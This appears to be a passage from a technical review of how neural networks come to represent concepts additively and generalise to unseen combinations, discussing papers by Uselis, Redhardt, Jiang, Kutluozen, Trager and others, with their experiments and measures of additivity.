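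Yang and colleagues place the boundary halfway between the average blue square and the average blue circle, which requires examples of both. Their formula therefore leaves out errors like the one in the slanted grid, where the colour steps are perfectly parallel but the boundary is in the wrong place.

### The minimum number of dimensions

Divisibility alone implies that $k$ concepts need an embedding with at least $k$ dimensions, so $d \geq k$, however many values each concept has. To prove this, restrict every concept to two of its values. A linear readout then separates each pair of values with one flat boundary, and the $k$ boundaries must create at least $2^k$ regions, one for each combination. In $d$ dimensions, $k$ flat boundaries create at most

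$$\sum_{r=0}^{d} \binom{k}{r}$$

regions, which is less than $2^k$ when $d < k$. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three concepts with two values each have eight combinations. The bound can't be improved, because a network can give each concept its own axis and space the values along it.

If the readout must give every correct value one fixed score and every incorrect value another, the minimum rises to $1 + k(n-1)$ dimensions for $k$ concepts with $n$ values each. Six concepts with ten values each then need 55 dimensions instead of 6. For two concepts, the minimum is $2n - 1$, the number assumed in Proposition 4.1.

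Uselis and colleagues tested how close training gets to the lower bound. They used no encoder, but optimised the embeddings and readouts directly for up to ten concepts with up to 96 values each, and looked for the smallest dimension that gave 99% accuracy per concept. The result depended on the loss:

| Training set-up | Approximate dimensions needed |
|---|---|
| cross-entropy over all values of a concept | $k$ |
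| a separate yes-or-no loss for each value | $2k$ |
| embeddings restricted to length 1 | about one more than without the restriction |

A likely reason for the doubling is that when values lie along a line, a single boundary can't separate a middle value from those on both sides. On a circle, which takes two dimensions, a single line can separate any value from the rest. The experiments used every combination for training, or a sample of 100,000 for the largest grids, so they measure how compactly embeddings can store combinations, not how well readouts generalise.

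### When the readout isn't linear

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng's bounds imply that a nonlinear readout can recover superposed concepts from fewer dimensions than a linear one can. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) applies these bounds to a million concepts, of which 100 are present at a time. With the unknown constants set to one, a nonlinear readout needs about 920 dimensions and a linear one about 20,000, while a typical transformer has 4,096.

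They also tested recombination by training on some sets of active concepts and testing on others. When given the true concept vectors, a nonlinear method that searches for a few concepts that explain each embedding recovered the concepts almost perfectly. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn both the vectors and a fixed way to detect them, did poorly on new combinations, mainly because they learned the wrong vectors. A network with good concept vectors can therefore recombine concepts even if their directions overlap.

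Superposition doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires a linear readout and treats every combination of concepts as possible. In superposition, only a few concepts are present at once, so most combinations never occur. Uselis and colleagues count fixed nonlinear layers as part of the encoder, so the theorem constrains the embedding just before the final linear readout. Earlier embeddings needn't be orthogonal or even additive.

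### Networks trained only once

Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem compares readouts that share an encoder but are trained on different sets, whereas developers normally train an encoder once on a single dataset. Stability places no constraint on a network trained once from start to finish, because there is no second readout to compare. Training such a network on a different set would also change its embeddings.

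Transferability also becomes much weaker, since it covers only one training set. In the original square, classifying the missing blue circle correctly shows only that its embedding is in the correct quarter of the plane, not that it is at the additive corner.

The theorem applies better to pretrained encoders, because many people train their own probes on them with whatever examples they have. Supporting reliable probes across a wide range of training sets is a reasonable goal for such an encoder, and the theorem describes the ideal geometry for achieving it.

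Related results for whole networks don't fill the gap. *Position* (2026) reports that Lyu and Li extended the maximum-margin result to certain deep networks in 2020 and observed growing margins in small image classifiers. These are margins of the whole network's output, so they don't determine how its embeddings are arranged. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) proves, without assuming a fixed encoder, that a system that solves enough classification tasks optimally must encode the hidden variables behind them. The theorem concerns performance on the tasks the system learned, not readouts trained with combinations missing.

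Yang and colleagues give an exact account of how concept steps become parallel during training, in a two-layer linear network with two binary concepts. They assume that the inputs and targets treat both values of each concept symmetrically, and that the readout is always optimal for the current embeddings. The final cosine similarity between the shape steps for red and blue objects is

$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1 - \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}{1 + \sqrt{\nu_x \nu_y}}$$

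where $\nu_x$ is the strength of the colour–shape interaction in the inputs divided by the strength of shape, and $\nu_y$ is the same ratio for the targets. If $\nu_x$ is 0.25 and $\nu_y$ is 0.04, the similarity ends at 0.82. If the targets are separate labels for colour and shape, $\nu_y$ is zero and the steps become exactly parallel, however strong the interaction in the inputs.

The training data in this analysis include all four combinations, so the parallel steps come from the structure of the targets, not from a need to generalise. In practical networks, the steps are also not always fully parallel. In a deep convolutional network that Yang and colleagues trained on images of three-dimensional shapes, the similarity rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

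## How varied training data produces additive structure

Yang and colleagues' analysis assumes that training includes every combination. When some are missing, it is less clear whether a network will still develop additive embeddings. Two papers from 2025 studied this by controlling which combinations networks saw. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* concludes that it mostly does not, while *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* concludes that scaling can. The papers disagree less than their titles suggest because they study different kinds of scaling.

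### More images of the same combinations

In their 2025 paper, Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from random weights. Each image had two labelled concepts with $n$ values each, and each value appeared in $k$ combinations in the training set. These combinations formed a diagonal band of cells across the $n \times n$ grid of all combinations. With $k = 2$, the band is the ring of cells from the proof of Proposition 4.1. Other properties, such as position, also varied but were not labelled. The network had one linear readout per concept.

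Uselis and colleagues used five datasets: dSprites, Shapes3D, coloured handwritten digits, computer-rendered animals on different backgrounds, and FunnySprites, a new set of abstract shapes. For each training run, they kept the version of the network that scored best on the test set. This makes the results look better than they would in practice, so the failures are stronger evidence than the successes.

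With $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, training covered six of the nine combinations, one more than the minimum that determines the whole grid if the structure is additive. The networks scored nearly 100% on those six but did much worse on the other three, where accuracy at recognising digits fell by about 78%. In every dataset at least one concept transferred fairly well, with drops from 3% (orientation in FunnySprites) to 17% (object colour in Shapes3D). The paper's overview gives the range of drops as 27–95%, which leaves out these smaller ones. Its summary gives 60–80%, a range that the main text reports only for a separate experiment on the amount of data.

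That experiment increased the number of images without adding combinations. The gap between familiar and unseen combinations stayed large when the training set grew from 7,500 to 30,000 images, and on two datasets to 120,000. (The paper describes the increase as up to fourfold, but on those two datasets it was sixteenfold.)

However, this experiment used $k = 1$, so each colour appeared with only one shape. If every red object is a circle and every blue one is a square, the colour and shape labels divide the images in the same way, so the images don't determine which readout should respond to colour and which to shape. If both readouts learn the same rule, at most one of them can classify an unseen combination correctly, and their average accuracy on such combinations can't exceed 50%, however many images there are.

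A more informative test in the paper's appendix used photographs of real objects with $n = 3$ and $k = 2$, and more images of the same combinations also didn't help there. In another comparison, a vision transformer trained on 13 of the 14 combinations per value in FunnySprites scored 66.0% on the remaining combinations with 60,000 images and 57.3% with 120,000.

### Three phases as coverage grows

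Accuracy on unseen combinations rose when Uselis and colleagues trained on more combinations per value (a larger $k$) with the number of values $n$ fixed. It also rose when they increased $n$ and left out only one combination per value, with the total number of images held constant. This second comparison also increases the share of the grid used for training, from 67% when $n = 3$ to 90% when $n = 10$. But accuracy also rose with $n$ when $k$ was fixed, even though training then covered a smaller share of the grid. The number of values therefore seems to matter as well as the share of combinations.

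To see how the embeddings changed, Uselis and colleagues measured four things:

| Combinations in training | Decodability | Additive fit ($R^2$) | Cosine similarity between concepts | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 10% | below 80% | lowest | highest | chance |
| 25–75% | 100% | rising | falling | 60–80% |
| over 75% | 100% | above 0.8 | below 0.1 | above 90% on most datasets |

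Decodability is the accuracy of a linear probe trained on all combinations, including those missing from the network's training data. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the embeddings explained by sums of concept vectors. Cosine similarity compares the vectors of one concept with those of the other.

The paper's summary differs from its main text in three ways. It starts the second phase at 10% instead of 25%, describes linear structure in that phase as absent instead of beginning to emerge, and gives the final cosine similarity as below 0.2 instead of 0.1. The phase boundaries are probably somewhat arbitrary, since the main text describes accuracy as increasing steadily with coverage.

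The middle phase is the most informative, because a probe can already recover both concepts perfectly while the network's own readouts still make many mistakes on unseen combinations. Trained networks therefore show the same difference between decodability and additivity as the earlier examples. An $R^2$ of 0.8 is also much higher than a conjunctive code would give. If each combination on a 10 × 10 grid had an unrelated vector, $R^2$ would be at most about 0.18. But $R^2$ also rises if the network stops encoding unlabelled properties such as position, which the two concept vectors can't account for, so a higher $R^2$ doesn't necessarily mean that the concepts interact less.

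The final phase requires far more coverage than an additive network needs. For coloured digits, ResNet-50 scored 66.0% on unseen combinations after training on 40 of the 100 combinations, and 95.1% after training on 80. On FunnySprites it reached only 80.1%, even after training on 93% of the combinations. Under Proposition 4.1, 20 cells of a 10 × 10 grid are enough, but the proposition assumes that the embeddings are already additive. Most of the extra combinations seem to be needed to make them additive.

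### More tasks built from the same modules

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, studied combinations of functions instead of images. Their main set of tasks, the *hyperteacher*, has $M$ modules, each of which is a matrix of weights $\Theta_m$. A task selects up to $K$ modules, gives each a strength $z_m$ between 0.5 and 1, and adds them to form a small neural network:

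$$f_z(x) = \Omega \,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_m z_m \Theta_m x\Big)$$

Here $x$ is a random input and $\Omega$ is a final layer that all tasks share. A second network, the student, receives $x$ and a description of the task, and must learn to produce $f_z(x)$. The test uses selections of modules absent from training. The formula sums the modules before applying the ReLU, so the correct output is generally not the sum of the outputs that each module would give alone.

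Ordinary feedforward students generalised to held-out tasks when the number of training tasks was large enough. Redhardt and colleagues held out up to 99.9% of the tasks, and accuracy on held-out tasks improved as the total number of tasks grew. The number of training tasks needed for an $R^2$ of 0.95 grew much more slowly than the total. Transformers needed fewer tasks than feedforward networks. Larger students also did better, even though a larger network has more room to memorise its training tasks.

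Redhardt and colleagues prove that a student can represent the general solution to within an error of $\varepsilon$ on every task using on the order of $M + 1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ neurons. They construct a network in which one layer adds up the selected modules' weights, using a number of neurons proportional to $M$. The next layers multiply these weights by the input, using the identity $ab = \frac{1}{4}[(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2]$ and approximating each square with short straight segments. The number of multiplications depends on the size of the small network but not on the number of modules.

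Memorising every selection of modules takes far more capacity than learning the general solution. There are 8,008 ways to choose six modules out of 16 and 906,192 ways to choose six out of 32, so doubling the number of modules multiplies the number of selections by 113 but only roughly doubles the capacity the general solution needs. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that networks learn the general solution because training tends to favour simple solutions, but they acknowledge that they haven't proved that gradient descent will find it.

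### Six ways to describe a task

The form of the task description mattered less than one might expect. Redhardt and colleagues tried six, with 16 modules and up to three per task:

- **Identity:** the list of module strengths.
- **Orthogonal:** the same list after a fixed rotation.
- **Language:** a written instruction that names the modules.
- **Invertible network:** the list after a nonlinear network has transformed it without losing information.
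- **Interval shuffle:** the list after a function has cut the range of strengths into intervals and rearranged them.
- **Few-shot:** examples of the task's inputs and outputs.

The table gives $R^2$ for linear probes that predict the module strengths, and for the student's own answers on held-out tasks:

| Description | Probe on the description | Probe on the third hidden layer | Held-out tasks |
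|---|---|---|---|
| identity | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| orthogonal | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| language | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| invertible network | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| interval shuffle | 0.73 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| few-shot | −0.23 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

With the last three descriptions, the probe does much better on the hidden layer than on the description itself. For few-shot descriptions, the probe on the description does worse than always guessing the average. The students had therefore converted a nonlinear description into a linear one.

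Networks with more decodable module strengths also generalised better, across different network sizes and amounts of training data. Linear fits explained 84% to 100% of the variation in accuracy. In networks that failed to generalise, the strengths were less decodable from the deeper layers, even when the description was the plain list. Giving a network separate concepts therefore does not guarantee that it will generalise, because later layers can mix them.

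These probes test whether the modules can be decoded, not whether their representations add together. Redhardt and colleagues also prove that if the student generalises, some function, possibly nonlinear, can recover the modules from the task description. Their evidence that the modules can be decoded linearly from the hidden layers comes from experiments rather than from this theorem.

They looked for the same relationship in four text-to-image models, using 27 families of prompts such as "A panda with melon as eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt". They used a vision-language model to judge whether each image contained the right elements, and linear probes to test whether those elements could be decoded from the image model's activations. Families with more decodable elements had higher success rates, with $R^2$ between 0.49 and 0.76 depending on the model. This is weaker evidence than the hyperteacher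 results because the families differ in many ways, and the experiment didn't control which combinations the image models had seen in training. A prompt that is hard for other reasons, such as one for exactly 17 foxes, could lower both decodability and the success rate.

### Which combinations to include

Redhardt and colleagues found that the training data needs to be connected, as in the colour–shape grid. Students did well when the training tasks were a random or balanced selection, but poorly when one module never appeared or when two groups of modules never appeared together. When two groups never appear together, more than one hyperteacher can fit all the training tasks.

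Uneven coverage was less harmful. Students still generalised when a few modules appeared in most tasks, but did noticeably worse when some modules appeared only rarely. This is probably because a network can memorise the few tasks that contain a rare module instead of learning the module itself.

Both papers support the idea that new combinations help much more than new examples of old ones. Redhardt and colleagues scaled the number of distinct tasks and drew fresh inputs throughout training, so their students never ran short of examples. Uselis and colleagues found that accuracy rises with $n$ even at a fixed $k$.

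The image classifiers needed training data that covered most of the grid, but the students sometimes needed less than 1% of the tasks. One likely reason is that a 10 × 10 grid has only 100 cells, while a small share of a million tasks is still thousands of tasks, and each module appears in many of them.

The image experiments also make shortcuts more useful. A network that recognises colour but not shape can guess the shape correctly half the time when $k = 2$, because each colour appears with only two shapes, but only one time in eight when $k = 8$. Training on the diagonal band therefore rewards mixing the two concepts when $k$ is small, whereas a random selection of modules provides much weaker shortcuts. The students also received a description of the task, while the classifiers had to work out both concepts from pixels.

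### Linear structure from next-token prediction

Experiments on coverage show when additive structure appears but not why training produces it. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for language models. In their simplified picture, each possible next token stands for one combination of yes-or-no concepts, so "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. A context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The model has a vector $f$ for the context and a vector $g$ for each token, and their dot product is the token's score. The log-odds of two tokens are then the difference between their scores:

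$$\log \frac{P(\text{king} \mid \text{context})}{P(\text{queen} \mid \text{context})} = f \cdot (g_{\text{king}} - g_{\text{queen}})$$

Suppose a context leaves both gender and royalty open, and the two are independent. The odds of "king" against "queen" are then the same as the odds of "man" against "woman", so the step from "queen" to "king" and the step from "woman" to "man" have the same dot product with the context vector $f$. If this is true for many contexts, the two steps must match in every direction that the context vectors span, though they may differ in other directions. Jiang and colleagues state the result as parallel steps, but the argument shows that the steps are equal within that span, as additivity requires.

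A further argument applies to contexts that do fix the gender. If the context requires a woman, the correct probability of "king" is zero, which no finite score can produce, so training keeps pushing the scores of "king" and "queen" apart. If the context vectors are fixed, this is the same problem as training a linear readout on separable data, and the step between the two tokens converges to a maximum-margin direction. That direction depends only on the context vectors, so the step from "man" to "woman" has the same direction. The two steps are therefore parallel but may differ in length, so an interaction term is still possible.

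The variety of contexts plays a similar role here to coverage. In a three-concept example from Jiang and colleagues, training includes only contexts that reveal the first concept or the first two. The step for the second concept is then the same for both values of the third concept but differs between the two values of the first. A wider range of contexts removes this dependence on the first concept.

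In simulations with three to seven concepts, steps for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. The steps stayed roughly parallel when Jiang and colleagues left out some contexts or combinations, used fewer dimensions than concepts, or trained with Adam. In the language model LLaMA-2, steps for the same concept were also more similar than steps for different concepts, but less so than in the simulations. This weaker match is to be expected because real tokens don't correspond neatly to combinations of binary concepts.

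### Linear structure from learning many tasks

Additive structure may also arise from training on many tasks that depend on the same few variables. In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) started with five continuous variables and scrambled them into an input with an effective dimension of about 190. They trained networks to predict, for each of several random flat boundaries, which side the five variables fell on, so the labels didn't single out any one variable.

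The embeddings were evaluated by training a linear readout on one half of the space of variables and testing it on the other. In networks trained on eight questions, readouts for new classifications transferred to the held-out half with over 90% accuracy. In networks trained on nine, a linear readout could predict a variable's actual value in the held-out half with an $r^2$ above 0.8. Networks trained on only one question placed all inputs roughly along a single line and discarded most other information.

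This happens because the answers are related. The answers to fifteen questions about five variables vary mostly within about five dimensions. Gradient descent strengthens the part of the embedding that predicts these answers, so a roughly five-dimensional representation of the variables comes to dominate the embedding.

Johnston and Fusi checked this with questions that lacked any shared structure. They divided the space of variables into blocks and gave each block a random answer. Networks trained only on these questions didn't develop linear embeddings, but networks trained on 15 ordinary questions and more than 45 random ones did, along with a smaller nonlinear part for the random questions.

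*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* gives a more exact argument, in which the network receives noisy observations of a point and must output the correct probability that the point is above each of several boundaries. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the network gives a probability of 84% for one boundary, its best estimate of the point must be 1 unit above that boundary. Without noise, every probability would be 0 or 1 and would carry no information about distance. In a plane, the distances from two boundaries that aren't parallel locate the point. In general, the network needs at least as many boundaries as variables, and the boundaries must point in enough different directions. With random boundaries that greatly outnumber the variables, the directions that represent different variables also become perpendicular. Experiments with recurrent networks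 and GPT-2-style transformers supported the theory, and the transformers reached perpendicular directions with fewer boundaries.

Yang and colleagues also find that starting with smaller weights brings the steps closer to parallel during training. The steps can stay that way for a long time, even if the final similarity is lower. More hidden layers make the steps more parallel if the targets have less interaction than the inputs. In the earlier example, the final similarity was 0.82 with one hidden layer, and in their linear theory it would be 0.90 with five. Small convolutional networks trained on Shapes3D showed both effects.

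The inputs matter more in networks with ReLU units. Even when colour and shape have separate labels, a simplified theory of very wide ReLU networks predicts exactly parallel steps only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than the shape signal.

These theories mostly concern networks that see the whole space in training. Johnston and Fusi withheld half of it from the readout but not from the network, and Jiang and colleagues' main theorems assume every combination, although their simulations left some out. So the theories explain why a network might represent familiar combinations additively, but not why it would place an unseen combination correctly. The best available explanation for that is still Redhardt and colleagues' unproved suggestion that training favours the simpler solution.

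### Does additivity cause the generalisation?

In Uselis and colleagues' experiments, additivity and accuracy rose together as coverage increased. Additivity may have caused the improvement, but greater coverage could also raise accuracy by making shortcuts between concepts less reliable. It also trains the colour readout on nearly every shape, so the readout may work despite a sizeable interaction term. The theory doesn't settle whether additivity was the cause, since the modified square in the previous section allowed generalisation without exact additivity.

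A direct test would change the geometry without changing the training data. For a network that misclassifies blue circles, one could use the fourth-corner rule to calculate where their average embedding should be, then shift every blue-circle embedding by the difference between that point and the actual average. If the network's existing readout then gives the right answers, the interaction term was responsible for the errors. The reverse test would add an interaction term to a network that generalises well and compare the resulting errors with those caused by random shifts of the same size.

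Another option is to penalise interaction among the training combinations while the network learns. If additivity matters, this should improve accuracy on unseen combinations more than other penalties of similar strength. The JEPA objective that Farid and colleagues added to MaskGIT is a rough precedent. It improved recombination without adding training combinations, though perhaps for reasons other than additivity.

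Yang and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They prove that, in very wide networks, two common kinds of nonlinearity cannot strengthen the alignment between steps that already point in similar directions. They therefore removed the nonlinearity from the block just before the measured activations in trained models, without retraining. In DINOv3, a recent version of DINO, the shape steps became more parallel or stayed the same in every layer. In the language model Gemma 4, they tested 18 concepts that each distinguish two languages, such as English and Spanish. The steps became more parallel for all 18, and probes transferred at least as well for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point.

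The model's training data stayed the same, so this is some evidence that more parallel steps help readouts transfer. But removing a nonlinearity also changes what information the activations contain, so the gain may not come from the geometry alone. The experiment also tested only new probes, so it doesn't show whether the models themselves got better at handling unseen combinations.

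## How additive pretrained models are, and how this is measured

Researchers who train a network themselves can control which combinations of concepts are in its training data. With a pretrained model such as CLIP or DINO, they can usually only examine the embeddings, often with a linear probe. A successful probe is weak evidence of any particular structure, because a probe can also succeed on an untrained network.

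Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, tested this on SVG-World, a set of cartoon scenes they generated. Each scene contains four people and two animals, and the probe must predict the 12 coordinates of their positions. Its score, the *forward* $R^2$, is the share of the variation in these coordinates that it predicts. The probe scores 0.93 on a pretrained ResNet-50, 0.95 on a ResNet-50 with random weights, and 0.995 on the images themselves, shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels.

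Random weights work because a wide random network computes many different nonlinear functions of its input. A weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth function of the image, including the position of a dolphin. Kutluozen and colleagues prove a version of this for random features, where the number of features that suffices grows in proportion to the number of concepts and in inverse proportion to the squared error allowed. Untrained versions of DINOv3 fit this pattern, with a forward $R^2$ of 0.45 at 384 dimensions, 0.66 at 768 and 0.74 at 1,024, though these networks differ in more than width.

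### Predicting the embedding from the concepts

A high forward $R^2$ is therefore compatible with two very different arrangements. The concepts may account for most of the variation in the embeddings, or they may account for very little of it and still be recoverable. Kutluozen and colleagues propose three diagnostics to tell these apart:

- *Reverse predictivity* runs the probe backwards. A linear model predicts the embedding from the concepts, and the score, $R^2_{\text{rev}}$, is the share of the embedding's variance that it explains.
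- *Spectral concentration* asks whether the embedding's main directions of variation follow the concepts. For 12 independent concepts, it takes the 12 directions of greatest variance and averages the share of each one's variance that the concepts explain.
- *Transfer* trains a probe on scenes in one visual style and tests it on scenes in another.

Suppose an embedding gives each of two concepts its own coordinate with variance 1, and has 98 other coordinates, also with variance 1, that are uncorrelated with the concepts. A probe recovers both concepts perfectly, but $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ is only 2/100.

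Even an ideal network may have an $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ well below 1. A linear model with 12 inputs can account for variation in at most 12 dimensions, so the score can't exceed the share of total variance in the 12 highest-variance directions. Kutluozen and colleagues therefore also report $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ as a fraction of this ceiling.

They first checked the diagnostics in a simulation. They passed two random numbers through 256 fixed random waves and then through a small nonlinear network with 1,024 units per layer. With random weights, $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ was about 0.2. It rose to 0.78 after they trained the network to report the two numbers, and to 0.99 when they added strong weight decay. The forward $R^2$ was 1.00 in all three cases.

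Their explanation is that a readout needs large weights to extract a number from a low-variance direction, so weight decay encourages the network to represent the two numbers along its main directions of variation. Spectral concentration was less informative in this simulation because the random network of this width already scored 0.71.

### Six vision transformers

Kutluozen and colleagues then tested six pretrained vision transformers on SVG-World, including DeiT, which learned from labelled images, and versions of DINO and CLIP. Each cell in the table gives the score with pretrained weights, followed by the score with random weights. The last column gives the correlation between true and predicted positions when the probe was trained on images in the other visual style.

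| Encoder | Forward $R^2$ | $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3 base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3 large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 base | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
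| DeiT base | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
| CLIP base | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

Pretraining raises $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ at least sevenfold, a much clearer difference than in the forward scores. But $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ still reaches only a quarter to two fifths of its ceiling. On CelebA face photographs, with 40 yes-or-no attributes as the concepts, DINOv3 and CLIP reach 28–36% of the ceiling, compared with 7–11% for random weights. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretrained encoders lie between the two arrangements.

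On SVG-World, the raw pixels of the shrunken images have an $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ of 0.17 and reach 42% of their ceiling, more than any encoder in the table. So these scores distinguish pretrained networks from random ones, but they don't show that pretraining organises the positions better than the raw pixels already do.

On simpler images, the random network often scores higher than the pretrained one. For DINOv3 on dSprites, $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ is 0.09 with pretrained weights and 0.61 with random ones. This is probably because a few simple properties account for much of the variation in such images, and the random network's embeddings vary almost entirely along one or two directions.

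The same experiments also tested the probe on unseen combinations, after training it on half the combinations of two concepts. On dSprites, its $R^2$ on the other half was 0.42 for the pretrained DINOv3 and 0.17 for the random one, the reverse of their ranking by $R^2_{\text{rev}}$. On Shapes3D, the scores were 0.95 and 0.96. Each score was almost the same as when the probe trained on all kinds of combinations. When the probe trained on half the combinations, its ordinary accuracy was therefore a better predictor of its performance on unseen ones than $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ was.

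The transfer test is more relevant to additivity, because visual style is itself a concept. If style and position contributed additively, subtracting each style's average embedding would remove the style's contribution entirely, and a probe trained in one style would work equally well in the other. Kutluozen and colleagues subtract these averages, but for the base DINOv3 the correlation still falls from about 0.95 within a style to 0.46 across styles. Some of the position information must therefore depend on style, perhaps because one style has a dolphin and a turtle where the other has two horses. The pretrained DINO models still transfer far better than their random versions, while CLIP hardly does.

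None of these scores measures additivity directly. If two concepts $x$ and $y$ vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1, the embeddings $(x, y, x^2)$ and $(x, y, xy)$ have similar $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ scores, 0.88 and 0.86. But $(x, y, x^2)$ is exactly additive, because $x$ contributes $(x, 0, x^2)$ whatever the value of $y$, while the third coordinate of $(x, y, xy)$ is purely an interaction between $x$ and $y$. Information about anything else in the image also lowers $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ without making the concepts interact.

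### "Ideal words" in CLIP's text encoder

In 2023, Trager and colleagues measured additivity more directly using CLIP's text encoder, which embeds whole phrases such as "an image of a melted cheese". They averaged phrase embeddings to recover a vector for each concept, and called these vectors *ideal words*. An ideal word usually differs from the embedding of the word alone because it reflects the word's effect in combination with other words.

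Trager and colleagues tested ideal words by using them to classify images from two datasets. MIT-States contains photographs labelled with an adjective and a noun, with 28,175 possible pairs, and UT Zappos is a similar collection of shoe photographs. For MIT-States, the standard method compares each image with the embeddings of all the pairs, while the additive method needs only 360 vectors. The table gives the percentage of images for which each method found the right pair.

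| Readouts | MIT-States | UT Zappos |
|---|---|---|
| embeddings of whole phrases | 7.7 | 12.4 |
| embeddings of single words | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| ideal words | 11.5 | 10.8 |

On MIT-States, discarding the interaction terms improved accuracy, so they probably contributed more noise than useful meaning. On shoes, discarding them lowered it slightly. All the accuracies are low, however, and good classification wouldn't prove that the phrase embeddings are additive. Trager and colleagues show that if an image's best adjective is the same for every noun, and its best noun is the same for every adjective, then replacing the phrase embeddings with their additive approximation doesn't change the prediction, even if the original embeddings contain large interaction terms.

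They also explain what exact additivity would mean for CLIP's probabilities. CLIP scores a caption by the dot product of its embedding and the image's. Up to a constant, this score is the caption's log probability. If caption embeddings are additive, the odds of "red" against "blue" for a given image are the same in captions about circles as in captions about squares, so colour and shape are independent given the image. Conversely, if colour and shape are independent given any image, and the image embeddings span the whole space, the caption embeddings are additive.

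Sometimes the interaction term carries meaning. When an image generator received the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word "house" changed the effect of "green" on the image. Trager and colleagues replaced the phrase's embedding with a sum of ideal words, computed from five colours and four objects, and the generator drew a green-coloured house. Removing the interaction helps if the user wants a green building, but it would produce the wrong image if they want a greenhouse.

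### A score for additivity

For image embeddings, Uselis and colleagues use averages in the same way. With $m$ as the average embedding and $u_{i,c_i}$ as the centred vector for the value of concept $i$ in combination $c$, their additivity score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c \big|z_c - m - \sum_i u_{i,c_i}\big|^2}{\sum_c |z_c - m|^2}$$

A score of 1 means the embeddings are exactly additive. Each concept value gets its own vector, so the vectors for a concept's values can lie on any curve without lowering the score. In the earlier example, $(x, y, x^2)$ would score 1 and $(x, y, xy)$ would score 0.86.

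This score would be hard to interpret on a pretrained model, because anything else the embeddings encode also lowers it. In 2025, Uselis and colleagues gave this reason for measuring additivity only in networks they had trained themselves.

Their 2026 paper deals with the problem by *projecting* the embeddings. They train a linear probe for each concept and keep only the directions that affect the probes' scores. They then *whiten* what remains, which means rotating and stretching it so that every direction has the same variance.

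Whitening prevents a few large directions from dominating the score. In an example from Uselis and colleagues, a two-dimensional embedding represents one concept strongly and doesn't represent the other at all. Its raw $R^2$ is 0.991 because the strong concept accounts for nearly all the variance, but whitening lowers the score to 0.564. Exactly additive embeddings still score 1 after whitening.

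After whitening, $R^2$ is the share of variance that concept vectors explain, averaged over all remaining directions. A score of 0.5 could mean that every direction is half additive, or that half the directions are perfectly additive and the rest are noise.

The procedure also makes measured additivity depend on the probes. Projection keeps exactly the information that determines the probes' scores, and whitening removes any effect of scale, so the result measures how additive those scores are. Better probes can raise it without any change to the encoder. Uselis and colleagues find that it rises as the probes train on more combinations, levels off, and then makes a larger jump when training covers nearly the whole grid. The ranking of the models stays the same throughout.

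### Scores for CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues applied the score to many versions of CLIP and DINO, and to SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but trained with a different loss. They used three sets of images that cover every combination of their concepts:

| Dataset | Content | Concepts | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | simple coloured shapes | 6 | 180,000 |
| MPI3D | photographs of objects on a robot arm | 7 | 64,800 |
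| PUG-Animal | rendered animals on varied backgrounds | 4 | 39,168 |

The pretrained models scored about 0.4–0.6 and differed little from one another. A CLIP-style network with random weights scored lower than the pretrained models on every dataset, with scores ranging from 0.12 to 0.42.

The random network must be partly additive, because its score is too high to be due to chance. If all 180,000 combinations in dSprites had unrelated embeddings, a few dozen concept vectors would explain almost none of the variance. The network is probably partly additive because its embeddings still reflect simple changes in the image. Pretraining contributes only the difference between the pretrained and random networks' scores, which is much smaller than 0.4–0.6.

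The pretrained scores are also far from 1. Since dSprites has exactly one image for each combination, any variance the concept vectors leave unexplained is due to interactions. Uselis and colleagues analysed this remainder in two models and found it spread over many directions, which they take as a sign that it has no clear structure. But whitening gives every direction the same total variance, so no direction could have dominated the remainder. A better test would add a vector for each pair of values, such as red with square, and measure how much more variance this explains. If the pairs explained most of the remainder, the interactions would be fairly simple, even if they were spread over many directions.

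### Angles between concept vectors

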